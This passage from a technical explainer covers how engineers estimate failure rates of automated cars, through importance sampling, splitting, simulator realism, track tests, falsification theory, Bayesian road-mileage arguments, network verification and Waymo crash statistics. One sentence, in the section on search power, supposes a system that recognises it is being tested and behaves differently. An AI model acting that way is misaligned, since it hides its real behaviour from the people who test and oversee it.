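Suppose the engineer simulates 10,000 crossings from q and 2,000 of them fail, with a mean weight of 5 in a million. The weights of the failures add up to 2,000 × 0.000005 = 0.01. Dividing by the 10,000 runs gives an estimated failure probability of 0.000001, or one in a million.

The precision depends on how much the weights vary. If all 2,000 failures have the same weight, the standard error is 2% of the estimate, and reaching it takes 10,000 runs instead of 100 million. If the standard deviation of the weights is three times their mean, the error rises to 7%. If a single failure had a weight of 0.005, it would supply half of the sum, and the engineer should distrust the result.

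The theoretically perfect q contains only failures, in the same proportions as in real traffic, so q(x) = p(x)/P for every failing x. Every run then fails with a weight of exactly P, so one run is enough to find P. Nobody can construct this distribution without already knowing P, but practical methods try to approximate it.

### When the sampler misses a failure region

Importance sampling can give a badly wrong estimate without any visible sign. Suppose the search used to build q found the dark coats but missed another failure, in which low sun dazzles the camera. Dark coats cause a failure in 1 crossing in a million and low sun in 4 in a million, so the true failure rate is 5 in a million. But q produces the low-sun failure only once in 10 million runs.

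If 1,000 engineers each simulate 10,000 crossings from q, about 999 of them never see the low-sun failure. They report a failure probability of one in a million with a small standard error, but the true probability is five times higher. The remaining engineer sees the failure once, with a weight of 4 × 10⁻⁶/10⁻⁷ = 40, and reports a probability of about 40/10,000, or 1 in 250. Every engineer's estimate is wrong, but the average over all 1,000 is correct, so the estimator is unbiased.

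A partial remedy is to keep some of the runs ordinary. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, draw a share α of their runs from a distribution s that concentrates on suspected failures, and the rest from p:

q(x) = α s(x) + (1 − α) p(x).

Since q(x) is at least (1 − α)p(x), no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). With α = 0.5, the largest possible weight is 2, so the estimate of 1 in 250 cannot occur. But about 5,000 ordinary runs have only a 2% chance of including a low-sun failure, so most engineers would still miss it.

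The limit on the weights lets Dietrich and colleagues derive an upper bound that holds for a finite number of runs. Let V be the sample variance of the weighted outcomes, in which a passing run counts as zero. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − β,

P ≤ P̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)(1 − α)).

The last term covers failures that never appeared in the runs. For 10,000 runs, α = 0.5 and 95% confidence, it is 0.0017, however good the sampler is. The engineer who estimated a failure probability of one in a million can therefore guarantee only about 1 in 600. Reducing the last term to one in a million takes 17 million runs. The guarantee requires this many because it has to hold even if the search missed an entire failure region, and only the ordinary runs protect against that.

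Dietrich and colleagues tested the bound on sets of starting situations from which a simplified model predicts that the system will meet its requirement, such as the controlled invariant sets of the previous section. In their first experiment, a car follows another and must brake to avoid hitting it. They computed the set assuming the car brakes at 8 m/s², then simulated one that brakes at only 3 m/s². They estimated the true failure probability at 0.845% from 100 million plain runs. As the number of runs N grew, the gap between their bound and this value shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, while the gap for a standard bound from plain simulation shrank at about 1/√N. Ten times as many runs thus reduced the gap by a factor of about ten, compared with about three for the standard bound. The faster rate cannot last indefinitely, because some variance remains as long as the sampler also draws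 ordinary situations.

The other experiment used a quadrotor with 12 state variables that had to stay within a range of heights. With a million runs, α = 0.15 and a β of one in a million, the new bound was 1.38%, a small improvement on the standard bound of 1.43%. The reference value was 1.37%. Both systems fail in around 1% of runs, so the experiments don't show how the method performs on much rarer failures, such as one in a million, for which engineers most need it.

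### Splitting and learned samplers

Multilevel splitting avoids the need to design q. It divides a rare failure into a chain of events that are each fairly common. A car that comes within 0.5 m of a pedestrian must first come within 5 m, then within 3 m, and so on. The failure probability is the product of the conditional probabilities:

P = P(ρ < γ₁) × P(ρ < γ₂ given ρ < γ₁) × … × P(ρ < 0 given ρ < γₘ₋₁).

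The engineer simulates 1,000 crossings from the operational distribution and keeps the 100 with the lowest robustness values. If the highest of these values is 4, that becomes the threshold, and about a tenth of all crossings score 4 or less. The program then copies the 100 crossings and changes the copies slightly. It rejects any change that raises the score above 4, and accepts the others by a rule that preserves the relative frequency of common and rare situations. Once it again has 1,000 crossings, it keeps the lowest 100 and repeats the process. If the threshold reaches zero after six rounds, the estimated probability of failure is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

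Six rounds of 1,000 runs would give a relative error of about 23% if all the crossings in a round were independent. About 32,000 runs in total would reduce it to 10%. The copies resemble their parents, so the true error is larger, but splitting still needs far fewer than 100 million runs. However, splitting depends on the score. If crossings at dusk score as safe until the detector suddenly loses the pedestrian, they may drop out in the first round, and the estimate will then leave out their failures.

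*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests two learned samplers, which are neural networks that learn to generate failures, on the driving software of a commercial automated truck. Earlier demonstrations had almost always used simple academic driver models. Torc Robotics, an automated-trucking company where three of the researchers work, supported the study. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway. At each time step, the program adds an error to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation that grows with distance. At 50 m, the standard deviation along the road is 2 m.

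Plain random simulation found no collision in 2,000 runs, which took 26 hours. A standard academic driver model collided in 40.1% of its runs. Of the two learned samplers, adaptive stress testing here used a network trained by reinforcement learning to choose the errors. After 1,000 training runs, it caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 test runs. The other, diffusion-based failure sampling, trains a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into new examples resembling its training data. In each round, the model generates error sequences and then trains on the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, a selection step that resembles splitting. It caused nine collisions in 300 test runs, at a computing cost of 52 cents each, compared with 2 cents for adaptive stress testing.

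The figures of 94.6% and nine in 300 both come from runs in which a network chose the errors, so neither is the truck's failure probability. Warner and colleagues did not estimate that probability. To compute the weights, they would have needed each network's probability density for a given error sequence, which is hard to obtain from diffusion models. The 2,000 plain runs do not narrow the probability down much. Even if one run in 2,000 led to a collision on average, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none in 2,000 runs.

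The collisions from adaptive stress testing took less effort to find but are far less plausible. Their error sequences had an average log probability density of −2,870, compared with −1,491 for those from the diffusion model. The comparison is rough because the runs differ in length, but the gap corresponds to a factor of about 10⁶⁰⁰ in density. Under the assumed distribution, the collisions from adaptive stress testing would add practically nothing to P. They also followed much the same pattern, whereas the diffusion model found more varied collisions.

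That verdict depends on the noise model. The collisions require errors that shift the other vehicle's perceived position to the left for some time. Warner and colleagues add up the log-probabilities of the separate time steps, which treats each error as independent of the one before. Independent errors almost never stay in the same direction for long, but a badly aligned sensor would produce errors to the left on every trip. A truck with such a sensor could therefore routinely have failures that are extremely improbable under the model.

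### Where the operational distribution comes from

Warner and colleagues treat the noise model as a limit that the perception system must stay within, rather than measuring their sensors. They argue that a truck whose sensors meet this limit should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This is convenient because the results then apply to any sensor that meets the specification. But the limit covers only the size of the errors, and a small error that persists can do more harm than a large one that averages out. Dietrich and colleagues also chose their distributions for convenience, using a uniform distribution for the following car and a truncated normal one for the quadrotor.

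To get a measured distribution, an engineer can use recorded drives, traffic counts, crash reports or expert judgement. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 235 studies and found 28 that build simulations from real-world evidence, mostly logs of recorded driving. Logs are good evidence about common situations but not rare ones. If a situation arises once in a million crossings, there is about a 90% chance that a fleet's logs of 100,000 crossings contain no example of it. Crash reports include more of the rare situations but omit the many similar ones that ended without a crash, so they cannot show how common a situation is.

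More simulation cannot correct an error in the distribution. Suppose one crossing in 1,000 involves a dark coat at dusk, and the car fails in one in 1,000 of those crossings. The failure probability is then one in a million. In a northern city where one winter crossing in 100 involves a dark coat at dusk, the winter probability is one in 100,000, even though the car and the simulator haven't changed.

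Errors in the tail of a distribution distort failure estimates even more. Suppose the car fails only when a pedestrian moves faster than 2.65 m/s, a jogging pace. If the engineer models walking speed as a normal distribution with a mean of 1.4 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.25 m/s, about 3 pedestrians in 10 million are that fast. With a standard deviation of 0.275 m/s, only 10% more, the share is nearly ten times as high. Both figures are far too low, because people jog and run for buses every day, and a normal distribution that fits ordinary walkers well gives those speeds almost no probability.

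If the assumed distribution of situations differs from the true one, the estimated failure probability can be wrong by at most D, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of situations. For an estimate of one in a million, this bound is reassuring only if D is about one in a million or less, and no realistic amount of recorded driving can establish that.

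Importance sampling lets the engineer check how much the estimate depends on the assumed distribution p(x) without running new simulations. The engineer keeps the existing runs, replaces p(x) in the weights with an alternative, and recomputes the estimate. If a plausible change in the share of dusk crossings moves the result from one in a million to one in 100,000, the money is better spent on counting pedestrians at dusk than on more runs.

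Some researchers use a rule instead of probabilities to decide which scenarios are realistic enough to count. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulated driver to cause collisions with an automated car on a two-lane highway. A collision counts only if the simulated driver kept a safe distance when starting the manoeuvre. A second search then replays the driver's moves from different starting positions and speeds. Within the same budget, the combination found 60–70% more valid failures than the trained driver alone. The roughly 200 distinct failures for each of the two controllers tested fell into about 12 patterns.

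The result depends on what counts as a safe distance. Humeniuk and colleagues assume that both cars brake at 5 m/s² and that the automated car reacts in 0.2 seconds. For a car travelling at v_f behind one travelling at v_l, the safe distance is

(v_f² − v_l²)/10 + 0.2 v_f + 5 metres.

When both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), this distance is 10 m. With the half-second response time of the pedestrian car, it would be 17.5 m. If the other driver pulls in 12 m ahead and brakes, a collision is the automated car's fault if the required distance is 10 m, but the other driver's if it is 17.5 m.

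A rule of this kind helps to find faults worth repairing, but it distorts an estimate of risk, because real drivers do cut in too closely and the resulting collisions count towards P whoever is to blame. The diffusion model found nine collisions for the truck. Avoiding four of them would have required braking harder than 7 m/s², which Warner and colleagues consider physically impossible for the truck. Those four are not evidence of a planning fault, but they would still count fully towards the probability of a collision.

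### From the simulator to the test track

Even with a perfect operational distribution, P describes only the simulated car. Lambertenghi and colleagues call the difference between simulated and real behaviour the reality gap and distinguish two ways in which it misleads testers. The simulator can miss failures that would happen in reality, which creates false confidence. It can also produce failures that wouldn't happen in reality, and engineers then waste time on these false alarms.

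An early direct comparison closely resembles the pedestrian example. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system from Baidu that finds obstacles by applying neural networks to lidar data. They built a detailed virtual copy of a test track in California. In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The search could vary when the pedestrian starts, how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate. The centre of the car always had to stay more than 2.5 m from the centre of the pedestrian.

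About 2% of 1,294 simulated tests violated the requirement. Fremont and colleagues drew the three numbers uniformly from ranges they had chosen, so this figure does not estimate risk. They picked two tests that failed in simulation (F1 and F2), three that passed but were close to failures (M1 to M3), and two that passed and were surrounded by other safe tests (S1 and S2). They repeated all seven on the track with a dummy on a motor-driven platform. The table gives the smallest distance in each run, with violations in bold.

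| Test | Simulation (m) | Runs on the track (m) |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | **2.23** | **2.06**, **2.24**, 4.02, 6.19 |
| F2 | **1.91** | **2.44**, 3.24, **1.58**, **2.24** |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 |
| M3 | 5.85 | **1.94**, 6.36, 5.73 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 |

Five of the eight track runs of tests that had failed in simulation were unsafe, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of tests that had passed in simulation, 14 were safe. The simulator was clearly useful for choosing track tests, since random tests from the same ranges would probably have produced very few violations. There were too few runs to conclude much more. The eight runs come from only two tests, and even if they were independent, five out of eight would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 25% and 90%.

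Two runs can also receive the same verdict for different reasons. In the run that ended in a collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In the next run of the same test, the car came too close because its planner switched between yielding and overtaking. Fremont and colleagues attributed four of the six unsafe runs to planning, one to perception and one to a wrong prediction of where the pedestrian would walk.

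To turn a simulated failure probability into a real one, an engineer needs two further numbers. Let a be the share of simulated failures that recur in reality, and b the share of simulated passes that fail in reality. Then

P(real) = a · P(simulated) + b · (1 − P(simulated)).

The track tests give a rough value for a of five in eight. If the simulated failure probability is one in a million, the first term is about 0.6 in a million. But b matters far more, because nearly all crossings pass in simulation. If one simulated pass in 100,000 fails on the road, the real failure probability is more than ten times the simulated one. The one unsafe run in 15 can't be used to estimate b, because Fremont and colleagues chose most of the passing tests for being close to failures, and the five runs of S1 and S2 are far too few. Fremont and colleagues report that about eight people needed half a day to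 set up the track and another half a day for some 25 runs. At about 25 runs a day, including setup, ten million runs would take more than 1,000 years.

Engineers can check for false alarms fairly easily by repeating each simulated failure on the track. False confidence is harder to detect, because any of the millions of tests that passed in simulation could fail on the track, and nobody can repeat them all.

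### Unstable, fast and detailed simulators

Some of the scatter in the track results came from the equipment; for example, a person started the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. To separate such errors from faults in the simulator, Fremont and colleagues measured the dummy's movements in four track runs and simulated each run five times with identical settings. They compared the car's paths by the Skorokhod distance, which measures the largest deviation between two paths in space (in metres) or time (in seconds). The average distance between the real path and its simulations ranged from 5 to 11. They concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

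The five simulations also differed from one another, by 1.1 to 3.7 on the same scale, although their settings were identical. The simulator is deterministic, so the variation must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator, where small differences in timing can change a decision. A falsification search stops at the first negative score, so if a test fails in one run out of 50 because of timing, the search may report a counterexample that nobody can reproduce, or may miss the failure after a single safe run. An estimate of P can account for these chance effects if each run samples them anew, as they would occur in the real car. Running the simulation on faster computers than the car's changes the timing and may change the estimate.

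More recent experiments examine which part of the simulation causes the trouble. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small model car around indoor tracks with obacles and compared four set-ups: pure simulation, a real car receiving simulated sensor data, mixed reality, and fully real driving. In mixed reality, the real car used its own camera and depth sensor, and the program inserted virtual objects into their data. Across hundreds of matched tests, differences in what the car perceived changed its behaviour more than differences in how it moved. Pure simulation understated how much real runs vary, and only mixed reality reproduced the real car's failures.

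A model car in a laboratory is weak evidence about a full-sized car in traffic. But if the result carries over, it is a problem for the pedestrian car, whose safety depends on how well a trained detector recognises pedestrians in images. Mixed reality would let engineers test the car on an empty track with real light, asphalt and camera noise, but the pedestrian the detector has to recognise would still be artificial.

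Realistic images also take time to compute, so engineers may be tempted to use a simpler simulator for most runs. Sorokin and colleagues measured how often a fast and a detailed simulator give the same result. They tested two driving systems that researchers also run on real vehicles, Autoware Mini and FrenetiX, in three types of scenario, including one where a pedestrian crosses in front of the car and it should brake. For Autoware Mini, the driving software receives the exact positions of all obstacles in the fast simulator but has to detect them from simulated lidar data in the detailed one. Over 592 scenarios, the two kinds of simulator agreed on 78.5% for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. Nearly all of this agreement was on safe runs, and only 1.7% of the scenarios ended in failure in both simulators.

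As a result, a search that used only the fast simulator did badly. In the pedestrian scenario, it ran 663 tests on average and found 17 failures that the detailed simulator confirmed. A search in the detailed simulator ran only 360 tests but found 76 failures. In another scenario, where a slower vehicle cuts in, the search in the fast simulator led to no confirmed failures, while the search in the detailed simulator found an average of 129.

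Sorokin and colleagues' tool, SimFusion, uses the 592 scenarios to learn where the two simulators tend to agree. It runs a test in the fast simulator if it predicts agreement with enough confidence, and otherwise in the detailed one. In the pedestrian scenario it found 247 confirmed failures on average, more than three times as many as the detailed simulator alone in the same time. It also misses some failures. When the researchers reran a sample of tests that had passed in the fast simulator, 20% of those in the pedestrian scenario failed in the detailed one.

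Missed failures are acceptable in a search, which only has to find some, but not in an estimate of P. In principle, an engineer could run millions of scenarios in a faster, less detailed simulator, then correct the result by running both simulators on a smaller sample and adding the average difference. This saves detailed runs only if the two simulators disagree much less often than failures occur in the detailed one. In the data of Sorokin and colleagues, the simulators disagreed on more than a fifth of the scenarios and hardly ever failed together, so most of the detailed simulator's failures were disagreements. The search had filled that sample with critical scenarios. The simulators would agree more often in ordinary traffic, but the estimate depends on the scenarios that end in failure.

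The detailed simulator also only approximates reality, and few researchers check whether its results hold in the real world. In the survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 222 of the 235 studies report some form of validation or measurement. The most common measures concern sensor data and perception, such as how accurately a detector works on simulated images or how similar those images are to real ones, and appear in 107 studies. Only 34 studies report safety outcomes such as collision rates, and eight of these report whether tests passed or failed or how often the automated system disengaged. An engineer can therefore often learn that a detector scores about as well on simulated pedestrians as on real ones, but can seldom learn whether a car that stopped in time in the simulator also did so on the road.

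## What a search that finds no failure shows

The case for falsification rests on an asymmetry between proof and refutation that is central to the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science. One black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans can prove it. Popper concluded that scientists should look for counterexamples, and that a theory should be judged by how well it survives serious attempts to refute it. Around 1970, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about software when he said that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

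Popper denied that passing tests makes a theory more probable, so a strict reading of him gives a manufacturer little help in deciding whether to sell a car after a search finds no failure. The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that a passed test supports a claim only if the test was severe, meaning that it would probably have exposed a flaw in the claim if there had been one. Ten thousand simulated crossings at noon by people in bright coats are almost no evidence about dusk, because a detector that fails at dusk could still pass them all. A hundred crossings at dusk by people in dark coats, who appear 21 m ahead, are a much more severe test. Defenders of falsification can therefore accept that a search that finds no failure doesn't prove the car safe, and still prefer it to a long record of uneventful drives in fine weather, which a badly flawed car could also have produced.

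### How much doubt a clean search removes

The power of a search is the probability that it exposes a flaw if the car has one. Let π be the probability of a flaw before the search and s the power. If a car without the flaw always passes, the probability that a flaw remains after a clean search is

P(flaw | clean) = π(1 − s) / (π(1 − s) + 1 − π).

If the chance of a flaw was 50% before the search and the search has a power of 90%, the chance of a flaw after a clean result is 0.05/0.55, or 9%. With a power of 30%, it is 0.35/0.85, or 41%, so the clean result has hardly changed the engineer's view. To reduce the chance of a flaw to 1%, the search needs a power of about 99%. Mayo would not do this calculation, because she assigns probabilities to the results of tests and not to claims, but in her approach too, the strength of the evidence from a clean result depends on the search's power.

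Repeating a weak search helps only if the runs can miss the flaw for different reasons. Ten independent searches that each have a 30% chance of finding a flaw would all miss it with a probability of 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. But on one of the neural fuel controllers described earlier, simulated annealing found nothing in 30 runs, while the Nelder–Mead search found a violation in every run. An engineer who treated the 30 clean runs as independent evidence would have been almost certain, wrongly, that the controller had no violations.

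Engineers seldom know the power of their search, because it depends on the flaw as well as the search. The same search may be nearly certain to find a detector's weakness in low sun but have no chance of finding its weakness with one coat pattern. Power also falls sharply if a system can recognise that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Bertolino and Strigini, in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, study how much trust a successful test justifies, given the probability that testing would reveal a program's faults. They observe that testers often form their beliefs about future reliability arbitrarily.

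Engineers can estimate a search's power by planting faults and counting how many the search finds. For the pedestrian detector, an engineer could remove all pictures of people with prams from the training data, retrain the network, and run the search without telling its operators what is missing. If they find 15 of 20 planted faults, the estimated power is 75%. With only 20 faults, though, the true power could be anywhere between about 51% and 91%. If a flaw had a 50% chance of being present beforehand, a search that finds nothing could therefore reduce that chance to anywhere between about 33% and 8%.

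Planted faults also have to resemble real ones. Engineers plant faults they can imagine, and a search that they also designed will tend to find those faults. Competitions for falsification tools have a related bias, because a tool's success rate there estimates only its ability to find failures that some tool has already found.

### What a failed test refutes

A failed test is also ambiguous. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because the prediction also depends on assumptions about the instruments and the conditions. If the car is safe, the formula expresses the requirement correctly, and the simulator is faithful, then a simulated crossing should produce a positive score. A negative score shows that at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which one.

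With the pedestrian car, a reported failure could have any of three causes. The detector may miss a person in a dark coat. The formula may be wrong, as it was when it counted a person leaning on the stationary car as a violation. Or the simulator may draw dark coats in a way no real camera would record, which would explain a failure that never recurs on a test track.

How much the engineer blames the detector rather than the simulator depends on what they believed before the test. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that the simulator draws dark coats badly, and that either this or a weak detector would make the test fail. If they gave the detector a 20% chance of being weak, a failure raises that to 0.2/0.28, or 71%. If they gave it only a 1% chance, a failure raises that to 0.01/0.109, or 9%, and they will almost certainly blame the simulator. A confident team can explain away one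 counterexample after another this way without making an arithmetic error, which is one way confirmation bias can enter a safety case.

The engineer can test each possible cause separately. They can feed the pedestrian's true position straight to the tracker and run the crossing again. If the car now stops in time, the problem lies in the detector or the simulated images. They can then show the detector real photographs of people in dark coats at dusk. If it finds those people reliably, the problem is in the simulated images. Popper's rule was to accept an excuse for a failed prediction only if it leads to new predictions that could also fail. The excuse that the simulator's coats are unrealistic satisfies this rule once somebody takes the photographs, because the detector could fail on those too.

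Uncertainty about what caused a failure matters less when deciding whether to sell the car than it does in physics, because the safety claim depends on the car, the requirement and the simulator all being right. If the simulator is at fault, the engineer must also reconsider every test that the car passed in it.

### Three over p

Operational testing avoids the problem of unknown power. Testers run the car in situations drawn from the operational distribution, ideally in real traffic, and count the failures. They don't need to guess where the flaws are, because each flaw turns up as often as it would in use.

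If the probability of a fatal accident is p per mile and the miles are independent, the probability of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To reject every car that is worse than p with 95% confidence, this has to be at most 5%. Then

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and n ≈ 3/p.

American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and n is 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND published the 275-million-mile figure in 2016. Strigini's *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs* converts that distance to 12.5 years of continuous driving by 100 cars at 25 miles per hour.

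This is a severe test in Mayo's sense, because a car with a death rate above the human one would have had at least a 95% chance of failing it. That probability follows from a short calculation, unlike the power of a search. The test also covers the whole car on real roads, so nobody has to extrapolate from the detector to the car or from simulation to real driving.

The required mileage rises quickly if deaths occur or the goal is stricter. With one death, the same confidence takes 4.74/p miles, or 435 million. Showing that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers takes 27.5 billion miles without a death. If a car's true death rate is 20% lower than the human rate, showing that it is lower by any amount takes about 5 billion miles, with around 43 deaths. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini described this limit for highly reliable software in general.

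### Counting what engineers knew before the drive

Before testing starts, the testers already know how the car was built and which searches it has passed. The figure of 275 million miles leaves out this knowledge. Bayesian inference can include it as a prior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible death rate before testing. But nobody has grounds for specifying a complete distribution, and choosing a formula for convenience can make the result more optimistic than the evidence supports.

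*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) requires the engineer to state only a goal ε, such as a death rate 100 times lower than human drivers', and a confidence θ that the car meets it. Many prior distributions are consistent with these two values, and conservative Bayesian inference uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

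When no deaths have occurred, the worst case is easy to find. All the probability θ sits exactly at ε, the highest rate that still meets the goal. The remaining 1 − θ sits just above the limit p that the engineer wants to demonstrate, where an unacceptable car has the best chance of getting through the test by luck. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is at least

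θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n ≈ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε).

For a car that must match human drivers, θ = 90% gives 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. A θ of 50% gives 273 million, almost exactly the RAND figure, and a θ of 10% gives 476 million.

The formula also shows how much a clean search reduces the road testing required. Suppose an engineer starts with 50% confidence in the goal (θ = 50%), and a search with a power of 90% finds nothing wrong. Their confidence rises to 91%, and the road test shrinks from 273 million miles to about 59 million. If the power was only 30%, the test still takes 240 million miles. Falsification can therefore complement operational testing, provided somebody can defend the figure for power.

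That proviso is hard to meet, because the search would need a 90% chance of exposing any car that misses the goal, including one that kills a person every 5 billion miles instead of every 9 billion. Zhao and colleagues place more hope in simple safety monitors that contain no trained parts, which engineers can verify by conventional means. But the earlier objection to such monitors still applies, since a monitor has to know where the pedestrians are. Strigini concedes that the necessary claims are too strong to be commonly believed yet.

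Conservative inference also requires many more miles after accidents. With 43 deaths, a θ of 90% and a limit 20% below the human rate, Zhao and colleagues calculate that 95% confidence requires 79 billion miles, compared with 6.4 billion for a standard uniform prior. No amount of driving supports a limit below ε, because the engineer claimed no knowledge of rates that low.

Strigini therefore suggests asking only whether the fleet will get through the next period without a death. With 90% prior confidence in a very low rate, if one car drives safely for a year, the probability of no mishap in the next five car-years is about 94%. If those also pass safely, the manufacturer has six car-years of safe driving and can run 30 more at the same confidence. The fleet can grow exponentially in this way, much as Bloomfield and Rushby propose for aircraft. However, the early passengers and pedestrians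 bear the risk that the prior confidence was misplaced.

### What a proof about a network covers

A formal proof covers every input in a defined set rather than a sample, so it cannot miss a violation of the property being proved within that set. For a trained network, that property is usually local robustness, which means that if the network gives the right answer for one picture, it gives the same answer for every picture whose colour values each differ from the original's by at most a small amount.

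A verifier works with ranges instead of single numbers. Take a neuron that computes 2a − 3b + 1 and outputs zero if the result is negative. If a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, the result lies between 0.9 and 1.9, so the neuron stays active for every input in the range. The verifier passes this range to the next layer, and so on to the output. When a range extends from below zero to above it, the neuron can either output zero or stay active, and an exact proof may have to check both cases. The networks for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu have 300 such neurons each, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several safety properties of these networks, using a method that rules out most combinations without examining them one by one.

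Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. In the annual competition for such tools, they now prove local robustness for image classifiers with millions of weights. Each proof covers every picture in a set, and these sets can be far too large to test. Each image in the lane example has 691,200 colour values. If every value can move by up to one level in either direction, the number of possible pictures has about 330,000 digits, so no testing campaign could cover a meaningful share of them.

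All these pictures look the same to a person, though. The proof shows that camera noise of that size will not hide this pedestrian in this coat at this moment, but it doesn't cover other pedestrians. Wider ranges loosen the bounds and increase the number of cases, so a verifier that varies colour values is far from being able to handle a change as big as a different coat. Some researchers instead vary a few meaningful quantities, such as brightness or camera angle, and prove more useful results about smaller networks. They still have no specification of a pedestrian to prove anything against. ACAS Xu avoids that problem because its inputs are just five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft.

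### Finding faults and measuring reliability

When a search does find failures, engineers can repair them, and the question becomes how likely the system is to fail in use after they have repaired everything the tests exposed. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, use this probability to compare operational testing with debug testing, in which testers choose situations they expect to expose faults. Falsification is debug testing by this definition.

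In their model, a program has several failure regions, which are sets of inputs that one repair would fix together. Region i has a probability qᵢ of coming up in a single use and a probability dᵢ of coming up in a single debug test. After T tests, a region remains only if every test missed it, so the expected probability of failure is

Σ qᵢ(1 − dᵢ)ᵀ for debug testing, and Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)ᵀ for operational testing.

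With one failure region and tests of equal cost, debug testing is better whenever d is larger than q. If the costs differ, it is better when d times the number of debug tests the budget covers exceeds q times the number of operational tests it covers. Failures involving pedestrians in dark coats at dusk come up once in a million crossings, so q is one in a million. If one search test in 1,000 hits them, d is one in 1,000, and the search is better as long as a search test costs less than 1,000 operational tests.

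When a system has many failure regions, a search can find many failures and still miss most of the risk. Frankl and colleagues describe a "debugger's nightmare" in which testers keep finding and fixing faults that hardly ever matter. In the pedestrian example, a search might find 500 failures like the person in the mirrored costume, each with a probability of one in 10 billion. Repairing all of them would reduce the risk per crossing by 5 in 100 million. The dark-coat failure, with a probability of one in a million, contributes 20 times as much risk, and the search may have missed it.

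The better method can also change as testing goes on. In one example, a program has one large failure region with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and 19 small ones with a probability of 1 in 10,000 each. Before any repairs, it fails in 0.29% of uses. The debug testers divide the inputs into 20 groups, one for each region, and test all groups equally. They are good at finding the large region but very bad at finding the small ones.

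| Tests | Failure probability after operational testing | After debug testing |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.250% | 0.226% |
| 1,318 | 0.193% | 0.193% |
| 10,000 | 0.07% | 0.19% |

Debug testing leads at first because it removes the large region sooner. After that it makes almost no progress, and operational testing overtakes it. Frankl and colleagues had to adjust the numbers carefully to give debug testing even this small lead in an example where operational testing was more likely to find some failure. They easily constructed examples of the reverse, where debug testing finds more failures but produces the less reliable program.

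For systems that are already very reliable, however, they think only debug testing might bring further improvement, because operational tests then hardly ever fail. But even if debug testing makes the system reliable enough, it cannot demonstrate this, because the share of debug tests that fail has no fixed relation to the share of real crossings that fail. Importance sampling can restore the relation, but only when the operational distribution is known and the sampler has not missed a region.

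All these results assume that a repair removes a failure region without creating a new one. This is often roughly true for the brake controller. Engineers repair the detector, however, by adding pictures of dark coats and retraining it, which changes millions of weights. If the new network handles dark coats but misses people under umbrellas in 4 crossings per million, the repair has replaced a risk of one in a million with one four times as large. A search therefore improves a trained component only if the engineers also check for failures introduced by retraining, and the old counterexamples are of little use for finding those.

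### What Waymo's miles support

The argument about operational testing was hypothetical for years because no automated fleet had driven anything like 275 million miles. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now come close. Its safety update of 24 September covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area up to the end of June 2026. Waymo (2026) announced the update together with an estimate that its fleet had prevented 841 injury crashes.

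Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% less frequent. For the hazard in the pedestrian example, Waymo's cars were in seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, while human drivers would have been in 93.

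Although seven crashes is a small count, chance cannot explain the difference. If the count follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare independent events, seven crashes are compatible with a long-run average between about 3 and 14, which is a reduction of between 84% and 97% from 93. Any serious doubt therefore has to concern the comparison itself.

Waymo raises the injury figures for human drivers because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the overall reduction would be 74% instead of 82%, so the conclusion does not depend on it. The benchmark accounts for where the cars drive but not for the time of day, and it leaves out motorways. None of the five areas has much snow.

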